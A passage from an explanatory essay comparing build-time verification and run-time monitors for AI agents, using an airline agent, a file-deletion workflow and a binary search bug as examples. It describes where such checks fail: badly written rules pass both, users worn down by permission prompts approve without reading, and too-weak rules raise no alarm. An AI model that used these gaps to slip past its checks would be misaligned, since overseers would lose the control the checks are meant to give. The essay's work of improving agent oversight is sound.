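A monitor also needs a specification, and a mistake in the rules themselves is as harmful there as in a template check. Soteria's verifier and monitor use the same formulas, so an agent that rebooks a customer to Miami would pass both checks, and the badly written rule is no reason to choose one kind of check over the other.

The reply is weaker for assumptions about tools. A proof must assume that each tool meets its contract, while a monitor can check what the tool returns against that contract. In the binary search example, Java's check of each array index didn't depend on the proof's mistaken assumption about addition, so it caught the negative position and reported an error. C has no such check, so the same line could read unrelated memory and continue with a wrong answer.

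Run-time checks also use actual values, which can help people notice what they forgot to specify. Before the agent runs, the file-deletion workflow contains only the pattern `*.txt`. During the run, the software can expand the pattern and ask the user to confirm the deletion of `foo.txt`, `bar.txt` and `notes.txt`. The user may spot the extra file even though nobody wrote a frame condition. But this works only if the user reads the list, and Meijer warns that people who are constantly asked for permission start clicking "Allow" without looking.

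Build-time checks are better than run-time monitors at exposing rules that are too strict. If a misplaced "not" makes a formula forbid every legitimate cancellation, no plan that cancels a booking will pass, and the developer will find the error before it affects customers. A monitor using the same formula would refuse customers' cancellations before the developer noticed the error.

Neither kind of check raises an alarm when a rule is too weak. He and colleagues found errors by auditing what the agents had done. Developers who use either kind of check need to do the same, and to compare the traces with the airline's written policy, because comparing them with the formulas would repeat the formulas' mistakes.
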